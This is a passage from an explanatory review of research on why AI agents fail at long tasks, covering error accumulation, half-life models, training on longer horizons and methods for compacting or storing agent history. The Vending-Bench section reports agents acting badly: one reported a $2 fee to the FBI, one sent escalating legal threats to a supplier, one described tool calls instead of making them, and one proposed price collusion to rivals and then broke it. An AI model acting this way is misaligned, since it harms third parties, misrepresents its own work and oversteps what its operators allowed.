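For a few tests, the context window is too small. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes BEAM, a benchmark whose longest histories have 10 million tokens, more than current models can read directly. It also describes LOCA, in which agents have to act as well as answer questions while the information they face grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. But agents may rarely fill their windows in practice. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which runs agents with limits of about 32,000 and 131,000 tokens, reports that most complete attempts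 spend little time near the limit, so some tests had to start from long saved histories to study what happens there.

### Running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, by the AI testing company Andon Labs, tests how long an agent can keep a simple business going. In the first version (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks up wholesalers, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second AI, called a sub-agent, does the physical work of restocking the machine and collecting the cash when the agent tells it to. Software simulates the suppliers' replies and the customers, who buy less when prices are high and more on certain days or in good weather.

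A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens at each step. It can save anything else in a scratchpad and two databases. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. One person with no experience of the task reached $844 in five hours, while GPT-4o averaged $335 and lost money. The agents were also unreliable. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476.

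Backlund and Petersson then varied the memory of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, between 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with more memory did worse, although more memory should have helped if the window had been too small. All three groups used the databases about equally, so the agents with little memory didn't make up for it by taking more notes. This suggests that the extra context did harm, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tested one model, ran each setting only five times and found large differences between runs.

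Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but its sales stopped after 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. They concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

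Their figures support this conclusion less well than they seem to. The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 and whose memory took 111 days to fill. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is 0.81. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory was full. That counts against the idea that a growing context caused the failures, since the context had stopped growing by then, but it is what we would expect if the agents were losing old information they needed. The high correlation could also arise without memory loss causing the failures, because an agent that takes many steps each simulated day will both fill its memory and make its first serious mistake in fewer days.

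The records of individual runs are better evidence that memory was not the main problem. Most breakdowns began the same way. A supplier gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to restock. The goods were due later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent then decided something was badly wrong and began acting on that belief, when it could have waited a few hours or checked its stock again.

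In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when it was still charged $2 a day, reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay. After a similar mistake about a delivery, o3-mini described tool calls instead of making them for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after it reread an email and found that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock.

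These agents lost coherence because they were wrong about the state of the business, though they could usually have corrected the mistake with one tool call. Their own messages then kept the mistake in context, which may have made it worse, possibly through self-conditioning. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, calls this context poisoning and cites Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent many hours of a Pokémon game looking for an item that exists only in a later edition. A larger window would keep such a mistake in context for longer. Notes might not help either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one.

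Later models do better on a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation that now lasts a full year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. An online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, puts the context limit at 69,000 tokens, still far below what current models can accept. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on an August 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

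That is about five times the best average in the first version, but competition, the new rules and the longer run of a year make the two hard to compare. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year with no competitors. An agent could earn less than that while staying coherent, by negotiating badly or choosing the wrong products. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Researchers have therefore begun to score separate skills and trace gains and losses to particular actions. The most useful experiment on memory would be to repeat the original comparison of memory sizes with a current model and many more runs.

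## Experiments that lengthen a task without making its steps harder

Most of the vending agents broke down after one wrong guess about a delivery. That fits the main alternative to the memory and abstraction hypotheses, that small random errors add up. Researchers can test this by making a task longer while keeping each step as easy as the first.

### Step accuracy and half-lives

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p (its step accuracy), errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

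H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, the task length H is about 69 steps if the per-step accuracy p is 99%, and 693 steps if p is 99.9%. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. The doubling argument included only two ways to work for twice as long, and halving the error rate is a third.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. For a model to have a 50% chance of completing two steps rather than one, its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%. For 128 steps rather than 64, it must rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, a gain that would barely show on a test of single steps.

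Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a task would take a person, its success rate halves with each further horizon of length:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of it.

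METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Ord cites them, were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the ratio that constant risk predicts, given the noise in the data. He judged that the constant-risk curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, but he made no formal statistical comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

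### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task to test the formula's assumption that step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The words gave the model its plan and the dictionary gave it all the knowledge it needed, so it had nothing to decide.

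The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although most of the smaller ones were just as good at the first step.

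Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall doesn't simply reflect old mistakes carried forward.

Models stayed almost perfectly accurate over long runs when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly fell, and it fell further when they also had to look the numbers up. The models had trouble keeping track of the state, here the running total, while doing something else. The state was a single number, so they can't have lacked room for it.

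### Errors that lead to more errors

As a run gets longer, the record grows and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of past mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the past answers were correct, a drop similar to the losses from input length described earlier. Accuracy fell further when more of the past answers were wrong. The record had the same number of turns in each case, so the further drop is direct evidence of self-conditioning.

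Larger models handled a long record much better than smaller ones did, but not a record with errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was correct, but they still did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing a text's existing pattern, including its mistakes.

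Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every past answer was wrong. The training may have led them to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, as the researchers did, may also have kept it from influencing later answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the problem.

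Thinking also let models do many more steps in one turn. Given several words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without thinking, while its thinking counterpart R1 could add over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it got each step right about 99.99% of the time. But a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups, so this score may overstate how well GPT-5 would do when each step depends on the one before. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

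Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies on the original task. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but it filled their context windows sooner, and they then did worse. Qwen3's thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes as they rechecked.

Deleting all but the latest turns worked much better, and the fewer turns the model kept, the longer it lasted. This worked because the latest total summarized everything the next step needed. In the invoicing repair, though, the same method would delete the owner's condition about the file format.

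Reasoning does not always keep the error rate down. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave advanced models puzzles that required tracking an exact state through a series of moves. The models succeeded 78% of the time with 10 moves, 34% with 30 and less than 10% with 50. If the error rate per move had stayed the same as in the first 10, they would have succeeded 47% of the time with 30 moves and 29% with 50. Guo and colleagues believe that the models' attention mechanism fails to track the state after about 20 moves, though success rates alone aren't enough to establish the cause. They recommend handing such work to ordinary software, which solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second.

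*R-Horizon* (2025) linked separate problems so that later ones depended on earlier answers. Even the most advanced reasoning models of the time did much worse on the linked problems and divided their reasoning badly among them. Poor management of effort, another of the rival explanations, may therefore account for some of the failures.

### Whether the risk rises or falls

Step accuracy fell as tasks grew longer in these experiments, but METR's data show the opposite trend. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a curve that lets the risk change:

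S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and usually near 0.6, with little change as models improved over the years. For people it was about 0.37. These values give the following success rates:

| Task length | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
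| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A person and an agent with the same 50% horizon would have very different success rates on much longer tasks. Ord noticed this gap in 2025 and suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks.

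METR's data may not really conflict with the running-total experiment, because they compare tasks of different lengths and don't show when an agent made its fatal mistake. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It would complete about 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, an agent that completed 55% of one-hour tasks would complete only 30% of two-hour tasks. The risk would therefore seem to fall over time, even though it stayed constant within each task.

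Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It is quite plausible, because the GPT-5 agent described earlier passed some tasks every time and failed others every time. The human curve could have a similar cause, since it combines people of different ability. METR's data are therefore good evidence against one constant risk for all tasks, but weak evidence that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

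The time a task takes humans also predicts failure better in some fields than in others. On METR's own tasks, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time this length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) drops a benchmark from its main analysis if the factor is below 1.28 for most models. That rule is sensible for measuring horizons, but the remaining benchmarks overstate how generally length predicts failure. As *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* points out, models also have different horizons in different domains, which a simple theory of accumulated errors can't explain. One could give each domain its own error rate, but would then need something other than length to explain why the rates differ.

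### Errors an agent can repair

In the formula, every error is fatal, but many errors are easy to fix. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps do lasting harm, so its 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Better error correction can therefore extend the horizon as much as making fewer mistakes.

A long run may also be the result of errors rather than their cause, because repairs take extra steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The paper describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Most of the other 96 could have contained a mistake without doing lasting harm.

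The ability to recover from errors seems partly separate from step accuracy. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models on chains of tasks with checkable answers. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models recovered well even though they couldn't complete very long chains.

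An agent can also try too hard to correct itself. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths. Those trained on the longest runs were the most persistent at recovering from errors but sometimes ruined finished work. On one task, an agent trained on shorter runs succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds, while an agent trained on runs up to twice as long succeeded in three and averaged 23. With only eight attempts each, this difference could be due to chance. In failed runs on another task, the agent wrote a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting fault.

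### Training on longer tasks

The experiments described so far lengthened the task only after the models had been trained. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, studied how task length affects training itself. They built tasks that required the same decision rules and the same kind of reasoning but longer sequences of actions. The domains were Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out.

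Length alone made training severely unstable, for two reasons. First, models learn by trial and error, and long tasks give them few successes to learn from. A model that gets 70% of its moves right will solve a 5-move puzzle 17% of the time and a 15-move puzzle 0.5% of the time. Second, when the model fails, the final result does not show which of the 15 moves was wrong.

*h1* (2025) proves a version of this for a simplified model of learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a full-length task, the number of attempts needed for each round of training grows exponentially with the number of steps. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth and works as well as rewarding each correct step.

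The training method matters too. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained agents on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. Agents trained with a version of GRPO, a widely used method, took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while those trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the shortest solution.

Kim and colleagues made training stable by reducing the number of steps. They let the model use macro actions, which bundle several steps into one, or divided the goal into subgoals. Both changes also improved performance. Models trained this way did better on versions of the task longer than any they had trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. If this holds widely, developers may not need to train agents on month-long tasks for them to be able to do such tasks.

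*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found much weaker transfer. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned four-step workflows from worked examples until it made no mistakes. It then completed 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. When researchers gave it a correct history before each action, it still chose the right action only 69% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50% in 16-step ones, so accumulated errors don't fully explain the failures.

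The two results don't directly contradict each other. Kim and colleagues found that shorter horizons help models generalise better, which is compatible with large losses on longer tasks. The small model also learned by copying examples. Its longer workflows gave it more and larger pieces of earlier work to keep track of, so memory could be part of the cause. Models trained directly on longer workflows learned those too, which supports the view that agents are bad at long tasks partly because they have had little practice at them.

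### Whether a macro action is an abstraction

The success of macro actions can support the abstraction hypothesis only if they spare the agent from working out details. An agent in the invoicing repair could send five edits in one command, but it would still have to work out all five. It could use a tested rounding function without knowing how the function works. Both reduce the number of turns, but only the function counts as an abstraction in the sense used here.

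Bundling more words into each turn does not reliably help on its own. Sinha and colleagues varied how many words the model received at once while keeping the total number of sums fixed, so larger bundles reduced the number of turns but not the number of lookups and additions. No bundle size was best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very small or very large bundles. Without reasoning, the models they tested could not handle even two words in one turn.

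Macro actions could have helped in Kim and colleagues' tasks just by giving the model fewer chances to make mistakes and making it easier to tell which actions had worked. To show that abstraction itself helped, researchers would have to compare macro actions that hide details with bundles of actions of the same length that don't.

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing abstraction because its model learns to write a high-level plan and then choose actions to carry it out. The researchers conclude that this structure matters more for long tasks than using a larger model. But a plan written for one task is not necessarily a reusable concept, and the running-total experiment shows that models can fail even when given a perfect plan.

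### How much is left for memory and abstraction

Error accumulation doesn't explain why individual steps fail or why a task needs so many steps. Memory and abstraction could affect both. At the 99.8% step accuracy assumed earlier, the 400-step invoicing repair had about a 45% chance of success. If a ready-made rounding function cut the repair to 200 steps, the chance would rise to 67%. If better use of the context window instead halved the error rate per step, the chance for the 400-step repair would also be 67%.

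This complicates the experiment proposed earlier, in which researchers give an agent ready-made abstractions and see whether it does better. The agent might improve only because it takes fewer steps, without understanding the program any better. The researchers would also have to check whether the remaining steps become more accurate.

The error experiments show that models can fail even when memory demands don't grow. In the running-total task, the model needs the same dictionary and one current total at turn 10 and at turn 1,000. In the terms of the doubling argument, N stays fixed while the task gets longer, and models without thinking still fail. Because N is fixed, the experiment can't show what happens when it grows. In a real repair, later steps may depend on dozens of earlier discoveries, and if an agent forgets one, the resulting error will lower the success rate just as a slip in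 arithmetic would.

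## Experiments on summarising, discarding and storing an agent's history

Deleting old turns helped models keep a running total. But in software repair, the latest turn seldom contains everything needed for the next step, so the harness or the model has to decide what else to keep.

### Four ways to shorten the record

Suppose the agent in the invoicing repair has nearly filled its context window at step 130. Compaction replaces its record with a summary. The model in *MEM1* (2025) writes a new summary at every step of a web search, from the question, its previous summary and the latest search results. Each summary has to include everything important from the one before.

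With masking, the harness deletes old tool outputs and keeps the rest of the record. The record would still show that the agent ran the tax tests at step 90 and what it concluded, but a short placeholder would replace the 3,000 lines of output. No model rewrites the record, so no facts get distorted. But deleting by age can remove logs the agent will need along with useless ones, and rerunning the tests may give a different result if the code has changed.

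With folding, the agent opens a branch for a subtask, such as finding every place where the program rounds an amount. When the agent finishes the subtask, it returns a short result, and the harness removes the branch's steps from the main record. PENCIL's erasure does the same for a model's reasoning. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train agents to fold. The harness also folds the history during training, and an extra reward guides when the agent branches and returns.

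The last method is to save every action and result in a file outside the window and let the agent search it.

Compaction and folding compress the history by replacing a long text with a short one that has to keep what later steps need, while masking only deletes text. A searchable log stores the history elsewhere in full, so the agent can't lose a fact but may never look for it. Developers can also combine these methods. In *Organize then Retrieve* (Hsu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes short notes that link to the raw record, and another searches the notes and opens the raw record only when it needs details.

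None of these methods guarantees abstraction. A summary can list forty failing tests in fewer words without naming the rounding assumption behind them all.

### Reasoning with a short carry-over

The simplest evidence that a small active record can be enough comes from mathematics. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in pieces inside an 8,000-token window. Each time the window filled, the harness deleted everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which might contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model then wrote another 4,000. After four rounds of this, it had reasoned for 24,000 tokens without ever seeing them all at once.

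The researchers trained a small model, R1-Distill 1.5B, this way on about 40,000 competition problems, and trained a second copy that could see all 24,000 tokens of its reasoning. The first copy did as well or slightly better on three mathematics competitions. A third copy, limited to 8,000 tokens of reasoning in total, did 5.5% worse, so the extra reasoning helped even though the first copy could see only the end of it.

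When the researchers let the models reason for longer than in training, the copy that kept the full record stopped improving, while the copy that carried over only a short piece of text kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens. A likely reason is that its context window never held more text than it had in training, so longer reasoning didn't expose it to unfamiliar conditions. This benefit comes from keeping the context short and doesn't require the carried text to be a good summary.

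The model did almost as well with a 4,000-token window as with 8,000, but clearly worse with 2,000, which left too little to carry over. Larger models could also work this way with no special training. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B kept nearly all their accuracy with a 16,000-token window and lost some with 8,000. They probably restate their intermediate results often enough that the last few thousand tokens contain most of what matters.

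Aghajohari and colleagues then tried to make the method fail by testing it on crosswords, where the solver has to remember every word already filled in. On 7-by-7 grids, the two models did about as well as with their full reasoning. They did worse on 14-by-14 grids, because the filled-in words might not fit in the carry-over.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the problem statement stays in context and a model that loses an intermediate result can derive it again. An agent that loses the record of a tax fix failing at step 90 can't recover it from the owner's instructions.

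### Leaving a long text outside the window

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input as a variable in a Python program. The main model first receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up and call a language model on the pieces, thousands of times if necessary. The code stores the results in other variables. The harness shows the main model only a short extract of anything the code prints, so the main model's context window stays nearly empty.

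The researchers compared this with several other methods on four kinds of question. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so some of the inputs were far too long for it. Its scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | Labelling and counting entries (131,000) | Comparing pairs of entries (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
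| Whole text in the window | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other models | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |

On the research questions, GPT-5 scored zero because the documents did not fit in its context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% when the documents were put in a file. Compaction did worse, but the comparison is unfair to compaction because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model used to save money, wrote the summaries.

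The pairs task is more interesting because its 32,000 tokens fit easily into the context window, so a larger window can't help. Each question requires checking nearly every pair of entries, as with software fixes that might each clash with any other. Using a file hardly helps either. Performance improved when code went through the pairs and separate model calls interpreted the entries. When those calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76%. Most of this gain must come from dividing up the work, with each call handling a small part and software keeping track of the rest.

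A recursive model that divides a problem badly can do worse than ordinary reasoning. On a set of hard reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% by ordinary reasoning and 51% as a recursive model, but its score fell from 26% to 6% in mathematics and from 40% to 11% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to break the problems down, the recursive model beat ordinary reasoning in all five subjects and solved 66% overall. This gives some support to the hypothesis, which Zhang and Khattab later proposed with Li, that people get too little out of today's models because they use individual calls badly. It also supports the abstraction hypothesis, because the hints gave the model a better description of the problem but almost no extra memory.

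### Searching a complete log

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from a complete log of their history. After every action, the harness adds the agent's plan, the action and the result to a text file, which the agent can search with ordinary commands or analyse with Python. The comparison agent has the same tools and can write notes for itself, but gets no log.

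One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. To score each level, the number of actions a person needs is divided by the number the agent needs, and the result is squared and capped at 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, so forgetting what it has already tried can lower its score sharply. With 500 actions per game, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24% to 41%, and two Claude models gained about as much. Claude Fable 5 with a log and 2,000 actions per game reached 95%.

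Shrinking the context window had almost no effect on the agent with the log. When Fox and colleagues lowered the point at which the harness compacts GPT-5.5's context from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, this agent scored 44%, no worse than before, although they ran the smaller setting only once. The agent without the log got steadily worse as its window shrank. Kimi K3 showed the same pattern when its limit fell from a million tokens to 100,000.

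Storing the history was not enough by itself. GPT-5.5 scored only 23% when it could read the log but not search it, about the same as the agent with every tool but no log. Text search raised this to 27%, Python to 38%, and the ability to write and edit files to 41%. Deleting the agent's notes and other files after every turn hardly changed the score of the agent with the log, but lowered the score of the agent without one by four points.

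Python probably mattered so much because the agents used it to work out the rules from the log. In one game, the agent wrote a simulator based on the rules it had guessed, replayed all its logged actions through it, and corrected a rule when the predicted boards differed from the real ones. A simulator that reproduces hundreds of moves is an abstraction, and the agent could test it only because it had kept the details. In another game, which involves steering two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with a log and averaged 34% without one. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows almost everything.

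The other test was NetHack, a dungeon game that ends permanently when the player dies. Each agent played the same dungeon five times in a row. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got equally far would win. In the first game, the log gave only a small advantage. By the fifth, GPT-5.6's best score so far averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3's averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it.

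A searchable log works well for these games because every board has the same format and a script can compare any two. In the invoicing repair, a script could find every failed test in the log, but it would have more trouble finding where the agent decided that an odd-looking line had to stay.

### Finishing a job from a summary

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested compaction in the middle of an agent's work. They ran an agent three times on each task and kept 200 tasks that it completed every time. For each task, they took a successful run, cut it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from that point with the original instructions and the summary. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

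Twelve models each wrote summaries for the agent, which finished 57% of the tasks on average. It did best with Claude Opus 5's summaries, finishing 68.5%.

The failure rate of about two in five probably overstates the harm that ordinary compaction does. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will succeed three times in a row about half the time, so some of these tasks would have failed on a fourth attempt even with the full history. The limit on actions was also tight. When the researchers restarted coding tasks from the beginning, the agent finished only 48.5% of those in the group with the earliest cut, though it had previously completed each one three times. The compression was also severe, because the coding histories averaged between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens at the cut and a tenth of that is only a few hundred tokens. The coding agent Pi, by comparison, keeps the latest 20,000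 tokens word for word.

The average combines opposite trends. In web research, the success rate fell from 53% for early cuts to 35% for late ones, although less work remained. In coding, it rose from 64% to 86%. A coding agent's progress is saved in the files it has changed, so summarising the history doesn't erase that progress, but a research agent's findings exist only in its history.

The researchers confirmed this by letting the coding agent continue with neither history nor summary. After an early cut, it finished 67% of tasks using only the files, slightly more than with a summary. After the two later cuts, having a summary raised the completion rate by about 14 percentage points. By then the summary could include information missing from the code, such as rejected fixes and the next step in the plan.

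Chen and colleagues also compared failed runs with their summaries. When a summary had left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work, and many agents ran out of actions. Other summaries turned guesses into facts, for example by changing "the fault may be in the tax module" to "the fault is in the tax module". This was more common among agents that stopped too early. An agent has little reason to check a false fact in its summary, and the error can end the job rather than only waste time, as a missing fact does.

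### Blocked actions and simple deletion

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, provide the comparison with full history that CompAct-Bench lacks. They used AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps and can look up most forgotten information again. At 590 points where the harness compacted the record, they continued the agent's run from the same state with and without the new summary.

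Compaction made the agent's first action afterwards more likely to be blocked or faulty, adding about 0.11 such actions per compaction, or roughly one for every nine. Over the next few actions, the agent also repeated more of its earlier lookups. A separate test measured how much the latest steps influenced the agent's next action. The figures imply that a summary of those steps had only about 40% of the influence they had when kept word for word.

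Agents with summaries also had trouble noticing that they had finished. With a 2,000-token limit, the agent ended the task at the final decision in 45% of samples when it had a summary and 77% when it had only the latest turns. With the full history, it did so in 67%. The last few turns show the agent exactly where it is in the task, which a summary of progress and plans may not.

Simply deleting the oldest turns was therefore a strong competitor. In a first set of AppWorld tasks, it did as well as summaries or slightly better at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Only at the tightest limit did summaries win clearly, by 73% to 42%. The final tests, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, gave less consistent results (in percent):

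| Method | MiniMax-M3, all tasks | MiniMax-M3, hard tasks | Kimi K2.7 Code, all tasks | Kimi K2.7 Code, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 86 | 75 | 83 | 78 |
| Delete the oldest turns | 64 | 33 | 58 | 28 |
| Standard summary instructions | 71 | 60 | 46 | 25 |
| Improved summary instructions | 77 | 63.5 | 84.5 | 72 |

The standard instructions come from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. With them, summarising worked better than deletion for one model and worse for the other. To improve the instructions, Min and colleagues generated several summaries at each of 12 compaction points and ran the agent forward from each summary. They then showed a model which summary had led to fewer blocked or repeated actions, and asked it to rewrite the instructions. The new instructions nearly doubled Kimi's score, although the researchers had developed them using only MiniMax-M3. Kimi could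 evidently already write good summaries, but the standard instructions had not led it to do so.

Summaries also did more damage on longer tasks, where the harness compacts the record more often. That fits the calculation that a fact will probably be lost after many rewritings, but longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons. Either way, keeping recent steps word for word and rewriting the summary less often should reduce the damage.

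Deleting whole turns is cruder than masking because it also removes the agent's own conclusions. In their study of when agents can forget their reasoning, Wang and colleagues did roughly the opposite of masking. They kept every action and tool output but deleted about 80% of the passages of reasoning from each finished step. Across 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, the average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read a quarter fewer input tokens. The agent later had to reason again or change its plan in 67% of cases where a conclusion existed only in its reasoning, compared with 36% where the conclusion was also in a file or an output. So masking should be safest after the agent has written down what it learned from an output, and deleting reasoning should be safest after the agent has acted on it.

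### Recording what is true now

All these methods start from what has happened. An agent's log might show that a test failed at step 40, passed at step 90 and failed again at step 120, but the agent only needs to know that the test fails now. The written belief state of Luo and colleagues, described earlier, records the current situation in this way. The model updates it after every action, and a separate check looks for contradictions and claims unsupported by the evidence. The system also detects when the agent is repeating itself or making no progress, and gives it guidance on how to change course.

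This method raised Qwen3.7-Plus's score from 63% to 89% on simulated household tasks and from 24% to 39% on finding the causes of failures in computer systems, compared with giving the model its full history. It also came first on the other two benchmarks and with both of the other models tested. Stronger models had less to gain on the easier tasks. For example, GLM-5.3 went from 93% to 97% on the household tasks.

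Much of the benefit came from the checks. On LOCA-Bench, the long-context agent test, removing the consistency check left all three models within about 2 points of their scores when given the full history. An unchecked list of what the agent believes is apparently no better on this test than the raw record. Without the part that detects and escapes dead ends, Qwen's score on the household tasks fell from 89% to 73%. That part mostly deals with wasted effort, which is a rival explanation for failure on long tasks, so the overall gain doesn't measure the value of better representation alone.

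The system also used about 1.8 million tokens per attempt on the computer-failure tasks, five times as many as the full-history agent. The main comparison did not include a full-history agent given the same extra computation to check its own work, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the form of the record.

### Room, distraction and representation

Managing an agent's history could help by fitting the work into the context window, removing text that distracts the model, or putting the information into a better form.

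The least controversial benefit of these methods is that they let a model work with a record too long for its context window. When the documents ran to millions of tokens, GPT-5's score rose from zero to over 90% once it could read them in parts. When the record already fits, keeping the full history is hard to improve on. MiniMax-M3 did better on AppWorld with its full history than with any form of compression. Kimi did slightly better with improved summaries, but the difference could easily be chance.

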